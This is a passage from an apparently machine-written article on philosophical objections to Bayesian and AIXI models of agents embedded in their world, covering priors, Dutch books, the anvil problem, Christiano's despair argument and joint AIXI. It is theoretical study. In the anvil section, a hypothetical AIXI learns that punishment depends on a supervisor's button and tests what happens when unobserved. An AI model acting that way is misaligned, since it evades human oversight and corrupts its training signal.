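# Philosophical objections to Bayesian models of agents that are part of the world they model

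## What a Bayesian agent is, and what it means for one to be part of its world

A Bayesian agent is an idealized reasoner that assigns probabilities to ways the world might be, revises them by a fixed rule when it gets evidence, and picks the act with the best expected result. Philosophers treat the model as a standard of rational belief and choice, and researchers in artificial intelligence have used it to define what an ideal learning machine would do. In the textbook cases, the agent is separate from whatever it reasons about, as a statistician is separate from the urn she draws balls from. But an actual reasoner, such as a person or a robot, is a physical object, and its beliefs and decisions are events in the same world that it is trying to predict.

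An *embedded agent* is a physical part of the world it reasons about and acts on. The philosophical objections to Bayesian models of embedded agents concern what Bayesian theory commits such an agent to when its model of the world has to include itself, its beliefs and its choices.

### Prior, conditioning and expected utility

The agent starts with a *prior*, the probabilities it gives to its hypotheses before any evidence. Its *credence* in a proposition is the probability it gives to that proposition, its degree of belief. Suppose the agent is about to watch someone toss a coin and has two hypotheses: the coin is fair, or it lands heads three times in four. It gives the first a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. The coin then lands heads twice. A fair coin does this with probability 0.25, the biased one with probability 0.5625. *Conditioning* on the evidence E means replacing the old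 credence in each hypothesis H by

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

The divisor is the total probability of two heads, 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5625 = 0.3125. The agent's credence that the coin is fair falls to (0.8 × 0.25) / 0.3125 = 0.64, and its credence that the coin is biased rises to 0.36.

The agent chooses the act with the highest *expected utility*, which it calculates by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding up the results. Suppose utility is money, and someone offers the agent a bet for 57 cents that pays $1 if the next toss is heads. Before the two tosses, the agent's credence in heads was 0.55, so the bet was worth 55 cents and the agent would have declined it. After the tosses, its credence is 0.59, so the bet is worth 59 cents and the agent buys it.

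Conditioning multiplies the prior, so a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero. Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on ideal learning agents, that no evidence can then change the agent's mind about the hypothesis, which is bad if the hypothesis is true.

### What coherence arguments claim to show

The best-known argument that credences should obey the probability axioms appeals to betting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent has a credence of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation. It will therefore pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays, so the agent spends $1.02 to receive $1. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent given its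 credences, that together guarantee a loss. Credences open to a Dutch book are "incoherent" in the technical sense that the philosopher Alan Hajek sets out.

The Dutch book argument has two parts, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) keeps separate. The conclusion of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti's version is that an agent's credences at any one time ought to satisfy the probability axioms. David Lewis's version is about change over time, and its conclusion is that an agent ought to plan to respond to evidence by conditioning. Both are open to dispute. Ramsey mentioned the betting point only in passing, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy there has been much confusion about what he meant to show by it. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, observes that the theorems behind Lewis's version need non-trivial assumptions about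 which evidence the agent might acquire.

Representation theorems support a similar conclusion, starting from preferences. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions (for instance, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C), then there are a probability function and a utility function for which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, notes that both kinds of argument rely on a link between beliefs and preferences, and that preferences do not clearly belong to the theory of knowledge.

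Even if we accept these arguments in full, they constrain only how an agent's credences fit together. The coin-watcher would be just as safe from a Dutch book if it had started with credences of 0.99 and 0.01, or if the coin had two heads, a possibility it never considered.

### The Solomonoff prior and AIXI

The axioms leave the choice of prior open. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant to serve for any subject matter. Take a universal Turing machine U, an idealized computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits from a fair coin. The *Solomonoff prior* gives to a string of data x the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

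$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here |p| is the length of program p in bits. Coin flips produce a given ten-bit program with probability 1 in 1,024 and a given twenty-bit program with probability about one in a million, so hypotheses with short programs get most of the weight. Leike connects this with Ockham's razor, the preference for simple explanations, and with a principle attributed to Epicurus, to keep every explanation consistent with the data. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives the other usual definition, a mixture that weights each hypothesis ν in proportion to 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν) is the length of its shortest description. The two definitions agree up to a constant factor.

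The prior's values depend on the choice of machine. This choice changes the error bounds only by a constant, but the constant can be large. No program can compute M exactly, though programs can approximate it from below. M can also violate the probability axioms slightly, because some programs stop producing output and their share of the probability is lost. Mathematicians correct this by rescaling.

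AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an ideal agent that maximizes expected reward under a prior of this sort. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its decision rule as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right.

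- **The environments.** Each q is a program that plays the part of a possible environment: it takes the agent's acts a as input and returns observations o and rewards r, which are numbers. Its length in bits is ℓ(q). The last sum collects every program that would answer the acts a₁ to a_m with exactly the observations and rewards listed, and adds up their weights.
- **The past.** The present step is k and the final one is m. Since the list starts at step 1, programs that contradict what has already happened drop out. This does the work of conditioning. The formula omits the division by P(E) because the divisor would be the same for every act.
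- **The goal.** The bracket holds the total reward from now until the end.
- **The plan.** Each sum over o and r averages over what the environment might return, and each max assumes that the agent will choose the best act available at that later step. The "arg max" at the front picks out the act that achieves the highest value.

Suppose AIXI is at its final step and only two programs still fit the past, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer, so AIXI's credences in them are 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose also that the shorter program gives a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and 0 for the right, while the longer gives 0 for the left and 3 for the right. The expected reward is then 0.8 for left and 0.6 for right, so AIXI presses left.

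The agent's acts enter the formula only as inputs. The formula has no term for the probability of those acts, and no program q contains the mechanism that chooses them.

### Realizability and the merging of opinions

The coin-watcher had no hypothesis for a two-headed coin. If it sees such a coin land heads twenty times in a row, it becomes more than 99.8 per cent sure that the coin is the biased one, and it will always expect tails about a quarter of the time. *Realizability* is the assumption that the prior gives the true world a probability above zero, and it rules out this failure. Game theorists say that such a prior contains a "grain of truth".

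The main reason to want realizability is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Let P be the true distribution over endless sequences of observations and Q the agent's own. The theorem needs P to be *absolutely continuous* with respect to Q, which means that whenever Q(A) = 0 for some event A, P(A) = 0 as well: the agent has excluded nothing that could really happen. Then, with P-probability 1,

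$$\sup_A \left| P(A \mid x_1 \dots x_t) - Q(A \mid x_1 \dots x_t) \right| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

The expression on the left is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one event, given the data so far. Realizability guarantees the condition. If the prior gives the true P a weight w above zero, then Q(A) is at least w × P(A) for every event A, so Q gives positive probability to every event that P does. The coin-watcher fails the condition when the coin is two-headed, because heads on every toss forever is then certain, and Q gives it probability zero.

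This is a strong form of learning because A may concern the entire infinite future. In Leike's example, if all ravens are black, an agent that satisfies the condition becomes ever more confident that they are, although it has seen only finitely many. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) states that Q merges with P if and only if P is absolutely continuous relative to Q. For the Solomonoff prior, the condition holds whenever a computable process generates the data. When the data form a fixed sequence, Leike bounds the number of wrong predictions at about 1.4 times the length in bits of a program that produces the sequence.

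How much this result should reassure an agent depends on whose probabilities P represents. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents the theorem as a result about two people. If they begin with different priors but agree on which events have probability zero, they end up with similar forecasts. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) describes a Bayesian reading in which the theorem then shows only that the first person *believes* their forecasts will converge. An agent cannot use its own probabilities to check that its prior covers the truth. Because the probabilities it gives its hypotheses sum to one, it is already certain that one of them is true.

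An agent whose predictions merge with the truth learns the consequences of the acts it takes, but Leike points out that it does not in general learn the value of acts it never tries, because it gets no evidence about them. Demski and Garrabrant note that when realizability fails, a Bayesian agent still predicts almost as well as the best hypothesis in its prior, but most of the stronger guarantees no longer hold.

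### The player and the inhabitant

Demski and Garrabrant, then both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use two characters to explain what changes for an embedded agent. One, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can reach him.

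Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Her own action is a fact about that environment, so she has no separate function to feed possible actions into. She is smaller than her world and cannot store even one fully detailed hypothesis about it, let alone many to rule out one by one. She is made of the same material as everything around her, so the world can change her and may contain copies of her.

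AIXI is in Alexei's position. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic". In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) likewise call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. Its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, is fixed, and nothing in the environment overwrites it. Leike considers the dualistic model accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but less appropriate for real-world agents, which are computed by their environment.

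Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI defines rationality only by constructing an agent much bigger than the world it has to learn about. They accept that AIXI is an ideal that nobody meant to run, and they defend abstract models against the complaint that such models are too slow to use. They also do not base their objection on the possibility that the physical world is uncomputable. AIXI considers only environments that a program can at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself cannot be approximated this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) observes that a world containing a second AIXI therefore falls outside AIXI's hypotheses.

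### Commitments, and two meanings of coherence

A philosophical commitment, in the sense that matters for embedded agents, is something the formalism makes its agent certain of, unable to express, or bound to value, whatever the evidence. An unrealistic assumption is not by itself a commitment. Physicists often neglect friction, for example, and their answers get better as the friction gets smaller. AIXI is certain that its acts come from outside the environment, because every program it considers takes them as inputs. The coin-watcher cannot express the hypothesis that the coin has two heads, so it has no credence in it, not even a credence of zero. AIXI ranks futures only by their sum of rewards, so an event that does not affect the rewards cannot matter to it.

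The line between being certain that something is false and being unable to express it is not always sharp. The coin-watcher can describe the event "heads on every toss for ever" and is certain that it will not happen, but has no hypothesis that would lead it to expect the event.

Much of the dispute also depends on the word "coherent", which has two meanings. An agent is *probabilistically coherent* if its credences obey the probability axioms and change over time by conditioning on evidence. In the ordinary sense, a theory is coherent if its picture of the agent and the world is consistent, so that the agent it describes could exist in the kind of world that agent believes in. An agent can have either kind of coherence without the other. It might condition flawlessly and never accept a set of bets guaranteed to lose, yet be certain that nothing in the world can affect the machine it runs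 on. A person who knows she is a physical creature may still give credence 0.51 to a statement and 0.51 to its negation. Dutch books and representation theorems concern only probabilistic coherence, so citing them does not answer an objection about coherence in the ordinary sense.

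## The boundary between the agent and the world

AIXI can learn much about the machine that runs it. If a camera shows AIXI its own casing, or a sensor reports the state of its transistors, the programs that best predict these observations will contain a description of the hardware. Critics who call AIXI a dualist can accept this, because their objection concerns the link between the hardware and the agent's choices.

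In AIXI's decision rule, acts are inputs to every program, and a "max" at every later step represents the agent choosing the best act. AIXI therefore values its plans as though its memory and judgement will always be intact. Even if a program describes a fire that melts AIXI's computer at step 10, AIXI still plans its act for step 11 as if the computer were working.

### The anvil problem

The usual illustration is a robot that runs an approximation of AIXI and drops an anvil on its own computer to see what will happen. Bensinger (2014) examines the case in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue that combines arguments by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with some of Bensinger's own. The robot may correctly predict that the anvil will crush the computer, yet expect to go on observing and acting afterwards. Bensinger finds it hard to say what the robot would expect to see. It would probably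 expect the same laboratory as before, but if it had often noticed grit on its camera lens, it might expect a clearer view once the camera was gone.

In the dialogue, an invented character called Xia defends AIXI. She suggests that it only lacks data, and that engineers could attach a scanner to its transistors to teach it how its computations correlate with its hardware. Bensinger answers that AIXI could predict every scanner reading and still be certain that its future acts will result from correct updating on its present memories. No observation can weaken this certainty, because it comes from AIXI's equation.

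Xia then proposes that a supervisor could train AIXI by lowering its reward whenever it lifts the anvil or walks towards a cliff. Since AIXI is very good at finding patterns, it should generalize from eight deadly things to a ninth. Bensinger thinks AIXI would instead learn to predict what its supervisors consider dangerous, so it would not learn to avoid hazards they overlook. It would also learn that the punishments depend on somebody pressing a button, which would give it reason to test what happens when nobody is there. Small punishments would not stop it from jumping off the cliff if it suspected a large reward at the bottom. A huge punishment might, but avoiding that punishment could then dominate everything else AIXI does.

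Xia's last main proposal is to change the hypotheses: programmers could add a special symbol for death and delete every program that outputs anything else after it. Bensinger replies that AIXI could then express its death but would not expect it. For any program that reproduces AIXI's past observations and then outputs the death symbol, he argues, some shorter program reproduces the same observations and continues with more of the same. Watching an identical machine die would not help either. A person who sees others die can infer something about a class of beings that includes herself, but AIXI cannot infer anything about its own computations from its twin's.

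Bensinger's remedy is to give the agent bridge hypotheses, which link an outside description of the world to the agent's own observations. He concedes that the proposal is informal and might have worse flaws.

### Silence and interference

Cole Wyeth thinks that Bensinger's account of death is partly mistaken. The ordinary Solomonoff prior already includes programs that output a finite string and then run for ever without producing more output. These programs can represent death without a special symbol. In AIXI's formula, a program that stops producing output before the final step never matches a complete sequence of observations and rewards, so it adds nothing to the expected reward. Suppose that programs with 90 per cent of the weight give a total reward of 5 for jumping off a cliff, and the rest produce no output after the jump. The jump is then worth 4.5. If rewards are never negative,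 AIXI has a reason to avoid actions that may end the output. If every available reward is negative, the best outcome for AIXI is that the output ends.

Bensinger's remaining claim is that programs in which experience ends would have too little weight to matter. He assumes that ending experience requires an extra rule, which makes the program longer. But a program that simulates the physical world and reads AIXI's observations off a particular camera may need no extra rule, because it has nothing to read once the camera is gone. It might search for the camera forever, or go on reading whatever now occupies the same place. Which behaviour takes the shorter program depends on how the program locates the camera, and Bensinger's argument doesn't establish which is shorter.

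Modelling damage to an agent as an end to its observations works poorly when the damage corrupts its choices but leaves its observations intact. If engineers put electrodes into AIXI's hardware and made it perform acts it did not choose, the simplest extension of AIXI to that history would treat the recorded acts as given. Wyeth compares this to watching a friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controller. Just as the friend's mistakes carry no information about the game, AIXI learns nothing about its own vulnerability from the forced acts.

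Wyeth's alternative ignores the record of acts. At each step, the agent recalculates from its observations and rewards what it would have chosen at every earlier step, and it treats those choices as the inputs to the environment. If its arm went left when it would have chosen right, the best explanation is an environment that sometimes changes its acts before they take effect. Let μ be the real environment, and let f be the rule by which the electrodes turn a chosen act a into a performed act a′. Writing e for a *percept*, an observation together with its reward, we can define an environment that includes the interference:

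$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}\,a_i,\; e_{<i})$$

The double bar separates the percepts from the acts that the agent supplies. The sum runs over every sequence of acts that the electrodes might have produced. Wyeth proves that when f interferes with his modified agent in μ, the agent receives percepts with the same probabilities as an ordinary AIXI acting undisturbed in the environment μ_f. If f is computable, the agent can learn about the interference as it learns about anything else. After some harmless experiments with electrodes, it would have reason to expect a falling anvil to interfere with its acts permanently.

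This agent remains a dualist. It expects to go on choosing perfectly after the anvil falls, but to find that its choices no longer have any effect. That belief may be enough to make it avoid anvils. But engineers must first tamper with the agent safely, before it meets a real danger, and any physical machine can only approximate the choices that the proof requires. Wyeth acknowledges that a machine with extra computing power might mistake its earlier, poorer choices for interference. He also accepts Bensinger's complaint that AIXI offers no insight into agents that improve their own programs, although he does not think an already optimal agent needs to improve its program.

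According to Wyeth, Hutter gives a shorter answer, which is that people believed for thousands of years that they had immaterial souls and mostly got along fine. The comparison doesn't show much about AIXI, because people also feel pain when they damage their bodies. Wyeth suggests that evolution dealt with the problem roughly, through means such as pain. An engineer could give a robot a similar signal as a negative reward, but Bensinger's doubts about training for dangers that nobody foresaw apply here too.

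### Christiano's argument from despair

The anvil problem arises because AIXI is too confident that it will remain in control. In *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that a physical approximation of AIXI is likely to fail in the opposite way, by learning so much physics that it doubts whether its decisions have any effect. He imagines the agent's computer inside an indestructible box, with one wire for its inputs and another for its outputs.

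1. The universe obeys laws that the agent can infer, and a short program can simulate all of it, including the computer in the box.
2. Specifying the signals on the two wires takes a further 10,000 bits. Christiano thinks that this is an optimistic figure for describing how the agent's outputs control the output wire.
3. The agent looks for a program that takes its outputs and returns its inputs. In what we can call the control model, the agent's outputs set the signal on the output wire and everything else follows physical law. In the physics-only model, the program ignores the agent's outputs and simulates the computer along with everything else.
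4. Both models predict the agent's inputs perfectly, since the simulated computer produces the same outputs as the real one.
5. The physics-only model is shorter by about 10,000 bits, so it gets almost all of the weight.

A difference of 10,000 bits makes the physics-only model 2^10,000 times as probable as the control model. But the physics-only model cannot guide a decision, because it predicts the same rewards whatever the agent does. The agent might therefore act as if the control model were true, since in that model its actions affect its rewards.

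Christiano thinks the agent is unlikely to accept the control model, because other programs of intermediate length also make its acts matter. One of them follows the physics-only model, except that it predicts a large reward if the agent outputs a certain 19-bit string. This "password model" is far shorter than the control model and fits everything observed so far equally well. An agent with such hypotheses would try the string, get nothing, and move on to another. Christiano means the example to be silly, and he concludes only that the agent's behaviour would be arbitrary. If the agent did accept the control model, the anvil problem would return, because the agent would believe that it controls the output wire by magic and would have no concern for its computer.

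Beneath the post, Wyeth objects that AIXI's programs have to account for percepts but are given the acts as input. He argues that as long as AIXI sees its motors do what it chose, its own choice explains their movements perfectly, and more simply than any physical explanation. He also expects the models in which acts have no effect, or only strange effects, to cancel out of the calculation.

The first reply does not answer Christiano's argument under his own assumptions. In his set-up, the simulated universe already contains the computer, so the signal on the output wire takes no extra bits to describe. A program that is given the agent's acts therefore saves no bits, and it needs many to connect them to the right wire. In an exchange below the post, Christiano considers whether a program could use the given acts to omit part of its description of the universe. He answers that the information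 in the agent's first outputs came from its first inputs, which the program has to account for anyway.

The premises are more doubtful. Christiano assumes for the sake of argument that an agent on a physical computer can perform perfect Solomonoff induction. No computer can do so, and no program can reproduce the acts of a true AIXI, so the physics-only model would not be a perfect predictor for a true AIXI. An approximation of AIXI can easily compare its own outputs with the signal on the wire, but it cannot check the physics-only model, because simulating a world that contains the approximation would take too long. Christiano describes this as a possible escape but does not trust it. A sensible reasoner gives some weight to a theory it cannot fully compute, as people do when they believe that physics governs their brains. An agent that could watch its own hardware would also see what causes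 the signal on the wire.

One commenter observes that for every model that gives a reward for a password, another takes the same amount away. Christiano accepts that all the strange models might cancel out, but considers this outlandishly unlikely. Wyeth thinks they should normally be expected to cancel out. Neither proves his view, and whether they cancel out exactly would depend on the universal machine that defines the programs' lengths.

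The argument also weakens when acts and percepts have a simple relation. Another commenter imagines a repeater station that sends the agent's output straight back as the first part of the agent's input. AIXI would quickly find the program "the input repeats the output", which is much shorter than a physical history of the universe that happens to contain the same signals.

### One distribution for acts and percepts

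The obvious way to remove AIXI's boundary is to make its programs predict acts and percepts together, instead of giving them the acts as free inputs. Wyeth and Hutter analyse an agent of this kind, which they call *joint AIXI*. It applies the universal distribution to the whole history, written as one sequence of alternating acts and percepts, so the same rules may generate both. The repeater is a useful test for this kind of agent.

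Let h be the history so far and a the act under consideration. Each hypothesis ν with prior weight w gives a probability to the entire sequence. When joint AIXI considers the act, the weight of the hypothesis becomes

$$w_\nu(h\,a) = \frac{w_\nu\;\nu(h\,a)}{\xi_U(h\,a)}$$

where ξ with subscript U is the universal mixture of all the hypotheses. The agent predicts the next percept by averaging the hypotheses with these new weights, and it plans to maximize expected reward as AIXI does.

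The formula for a hypothesis's weight includes the act, so the act is evidence about which world the agent is in. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight, and one gives the act "left" a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. If the agent considers "left", the hypotheses' weights become 0.9 and 0.1. In AIXI's calculation, they would stay at 0.5 each until a percept arrived.

Wyeth and Hutter also show that assuming independence between the agent's policy and its environment would restore the boundary. Under this assumption, every hypothesis consists of a policy that generates the acts and an environment that generates the percepts, and the prior weight of the pair is the product of their separate weights. The acts then carry no information about the environment, and the agent's predictions agree with AIXI's up to a constant factor. In probabilistic terms, AIXI's dualism is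 this independence assumption. An embedded agent has reason to doubt it, because the same physical laws govern its computer and its surroundings.

Joint AIXI has trouble with a world that is hardly more complicated than the repeater. The agent has two acts, 0 and 1, and observes only its reward, which equals its act. A person would understand this world after a few moves. But Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that there is a binary sequence in which every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, yet the universal distribution's predictions of those copies never converge to the correct values. If we read the odd bits as acts and the even bits as rewards, joint AIXI's predictor fails on this sequence in the same way.

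More exactly, at infinitely many steps the predictor gives the correct reward a probability below some fixed number less than 1. The probability of all the rewards so far is the product of the probabilities at each step. If the fixed number is 0.9, this product is below 0.9 to the power 100, or about 0.00003, after 100 such steps, and it falls towards zero. AIXI's own mixture cannot fail like this because it includes the copying world with some fixed weight, and the probability it gives to the correct rewards never falls below that weight, whatever the agent does.

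Wyeth and Hutter also have a positive result, which requires *normalizing* the distribution, or dividing the probability of each possible next symbol by the total for all of them at every step. This rescaling, which the Solomonoff prior also needs, makes up for the probability lost to programs that stop producing output. With it, the probability of the correct percept approaches 1 in any deterministic environment that continues to supply percepts, whatever acts the agent takes.

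The copying world is deterministic, so the positive result applies to it too, even for the sequence of acts that defeats the original predictor. So joint AIXI does not keep expecting the wrong reward, since dividing by the total could not correct that error. The missing probability belongs to hypotheses on which the history stops. At infinitely many steps, the unnormalized predictor assigns a substantial probability to there being no further percept. An agent that stops treating its acts as free inputs can therefore become too ready to expect its experience to end, which is nearly the opposite of Bensinger's complaint about AIXI.

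The negative theorem does not show that joint AIXI would behave badly, because it concerns acts that an adversary picks to cause trouble, and joint AIXI picks its own. In the copying world, the best policy is always to choose 1. If joint AIXI settled on that policy, the history would become an endless row of 1s, which the universal distribution learns to predict. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because they have no useful guarantee about the agent's acts. The sequence that causes the failure cannot be computable, but the agent's policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so computability alone does not rule the sequence out. It is unknown whether joint AIXI would ever produce it.

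The positive theorem also does not show that joint AIXI would behave well. It covers only deterministic environments, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to environments that involve chance. It also gives no bound on how long the learning takes. They would like to prove that the agent learns quickly, for the actions it actually takes, in every environment that AIXI considers, but they have not done so.

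A variant that does better in one respect turns each joint hypothesis about acts and percepts into an environment before mixing, rather than mixing the hypotheses first and then deriving predictions about percepts. A hypothesis then gains or loses weight only according to how well it predicts percepts, although it may still contain a common cause of acts and percepts. This mixture assigns any series of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture assigns it, so it learns the copying world on every sequence of acts. An agent can therefore consider hypotheses in which its acts have causes without giving them more weight for predicting its acts.

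*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that Wyeth and Hutter offered joint AIXI to illustrate what goes wrong, not as a design they recommend. It adds that joint AIXI probably cannot be approximated from below. If so, its interaction with even a simple environment may fall outside its hypotheses. The formula no longer separates the agent from its world, but the agent is still too powerful to appear in its own model. Wyeth and Hutter think that reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses include reasoners as powerful as itself, resolves this difficulty neatly.

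### Whether choice requires inputs and outputs

Michael Cohen, a computer scientist who has worked with Hutter, thinks the boundary doesn't need fixing. He developed his defence while examining whether a program trained to imitate people could be dangerous, a question he and Hutter take up in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). Cohen distinguishes the world, which has no inputs or outputs, from a model of the world. An agent that uses a model to choose must be able to consider what would follow from each of several acts. The model must therefore either take the acts as inputs or produce them as outputs with certain probabilities, so that the agent can condition on each act.

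On Cohen's view, an agent could not make a decision from a perfect record of the physical world alone. The record would contain the act the agent takes and the consequences of that act, but nothing about the acts it does not take. The rules that attach an act to the model are not part of physics, and Cohen sees no philosophical mistake in that. The critics have not produced a complete formal theory without inputs and outputs, which he also counts as some evidence for his view.

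Orseau and Ring's *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) presents a formal framework in which the environment performs all of the agent's computations. In the most extreme version, the agent is a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but suspect it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. Their doubt gives Cohen some support. Once the agent is only a pattern of bits, the theory does little to explain what makes one pattern a good decision-maker.

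The obvious objection to Cohen is that physics contains no labelled input and output channels. Demski and Garrabrant make this point when they say that an embedded agent has to improve an environment that is "not of type 'function'". An engineer can model a robot's choice to press a button as a signal in the processor, a current in the motor or a movement of the arm, and the laws of nature don't favour any of these options. Cohen agrees that physics does not fix the rule, so the question is whether it matters which rule the agent uses.

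Christiano's two models predict the same percepts for every act the agent actually takes, but they differ on what would happen if it acted otherwise. The agent observes only the consequences of the acts it takes, so its evidence cannot favor either model, and its prior determines which one it uses. An agent with the control model tries to influence the world, while an agent with the physics-only model has no reason to prefer any act to any other. Cohen's argument establishes that the agent needs some account of what its acts would bring about, but not that AIXI's account is right or that the shortest program will supply a good one.

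The argument that a model needs acts as inputs defends only part of what AIXI's critics attack. A model can take acts as inputs and still allow the world to interfere with them, as Wyeth's electrodes do. The anvil problem comes from AIXI's assumption, expressed by the series of "max" signs, that it will choose perfectly at every later step. The need for inputs does not justify that assumption. For example, a chess program can account for the possibility that somebody will switch it off and still take moves as inputs to its model of the game.

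Joint AIXI shows that a model does not need a separate channel for acts. It treats the agent's acts as events in the same history as everything else and compares them by conditioning on each in turn, which Cohen's distinction allows. But the agent must then assign probabilities to its own acts before deciding what to do. AIXI avoids this by leaving its acts out of its hypotheses, much as Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility keeps acts separate from states of the world.

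## Probabilities for one's own choices

Leonard Savage published his theory of expected utility in 1954, and economists still use it as their standard account of rational choice. He built it from three kinds of object. *States* are ways the world might be, *consequences* are what the agent ends up with, and an *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to each state.

Gaifman and Liu retell Savage's omelet example in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*. John's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. He could break it into the bowl, which would give him a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, but no omelet and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. He could also throw the egg away, or break it into a saucer first and have a saucer to wash.

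Savage's representation theorem derives a unique probability distribution over states, and a utility function over consequences, from an agent's preferences among acts. His proof counts every function from states to consequences as an act, so it requires preferences among far more acts than the agent could ever perform. In his omelet problem, the sixth egg is either good or rotten, and there are six possible consequences. That makes 36 functions, but the cook has only three options. One of the other 33 functions produces a six-egg omelet if the sixth egg is rotten and ruins everything if it is good.

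### Richness and austerity

In his doctoral dissertation, *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, Herrmann (2023) asks what a theory of choice needs if the agent regards herself as a part of nature like any other. He sets two requirements. *Richness* means that the agent's model covers everything she reasons about, including herself, and *austerity* means that it contains nothing she considers impossible.

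Savage's theory fails both. John has credences about the egg, but "I will use the saucer" is not an event in his model, so he has no credence in it. He must also rank the magical omelet. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave another example, an act that brings about nuclear war if a coin lands heads and fine weather if it doesn't. To treat this act as a real option, an agent would have to suppose that tossing a coin can start a war. That supposition would change the credences that her preferences were supposed to reveal.

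A defender of Savage can reduce the number of impossible acts. Gaifman and Liu object to Savage's assumption that every consequence has a "constant act" that produces it in every state. They imagine a traveller who goes to the airport and finds that her flight is cancelled. "Arrived by plane" is then impossible, yet Savage's agent must still rank an act that has this consequence. They prove that two constant acts, one better than the other, are enough to derive utilities for acts with finitely many consequences. But they keep Savage's assumption that any two acts can be combined into one that follows the first if some event happens and the second if it doesn't. So for any event, the agent must still rank an act that yields the better outcome if the event happens and the worse one if it doesn't. The change also doesn't give the agent probabilities for her own acts.

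### The Jeffrey–Bolker alternative

Jeffrey's theory, which he published in 1965 and for which Ethan Bolker supplied much of the mathematics, has only one kind of object. States, acts and consequences are all propositions, and the agent has credences and preferences about all of them. She can join propositions with "and", "or" and "not", but she need not consider any causal link that she does not believe in. The *desirability* of a proposition A is an average over the ways in which it might be true:

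$$U(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \mid A)\;U(A \wedge S_i)$$

The S's are any list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Suppose the traveller has a credence of 0.6 that she will go to the airport and 0.4 that she will take the train. She thinks the flight has a 10 per cent chance of being cancelled, whichever she does. Flying is worth 10 to her, being stranded at the airport is worth 0, and the train is worth 8. The desirability of going to the airport is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so she prefers it to the train.

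We can also calculate this from her unconditional credences. She gives 0.54 to going to the airport and flying, and 0.06 to going and being stranded, so the desirability is (0.54 × 10 + 0.06 × 0) / 0.6, which is again 9. If she had thought she was half as likely to go to the airport, the top and bottom of the fraction would both have halved and the result would still be 9, because her credence in the act cancels out unless it is zero.

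Austerity changes which preferences count as reasonable. Suppose an agent gives nuclear war next week a value of −1,000 and a probability of 0.001, fine weather a value of 1 and a probability of 0.5, and receiving a billion dollars a value of 100 and a probability of one in a million. She thinks no two of these will happen together. She would much rather have the money than the fine weather. But "war or fine weather" has a desirability of about −1, because if it is true, the weather will probably be fine, while "war or a billion dollars" has a desirability of about −999. In Savage's theory, replacing the fine weather in an act with the billion dollars always improves the act, because the agent has to imagine the money arriving with the same probability as the fine weather.

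Jeffrey and Bolker's sparser framework yields a weaker theorem, in which an agent's preferences no longer determine her credences. For example, suppose one agent has a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads, and values heads at 1 and tails at −1. Another has a credence of 0.6 in heads, and values heads at 5/6 and tails at −5/4. If nothing else matters to them, both agents rank every proposition in the same order. Preferences do determine credences under further conditions, such as when desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, and Herrmann assumes that some such condition holds.

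### Whether deliberation crowds out prediction

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn think that a theory of choice *should* leave the agent's acts without probabilities. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) puts the question at issue as whether someone can treat an action as a live option and also assign a probability to doing it. Levi's slogan for his answer was that deliberation crowds out prediction. His argument in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) concerns an agent who prefers option *a* to option *b*:

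1. While she is choosing, she must regard each option as a serious possibility. She cannot be certain that she will not take it.
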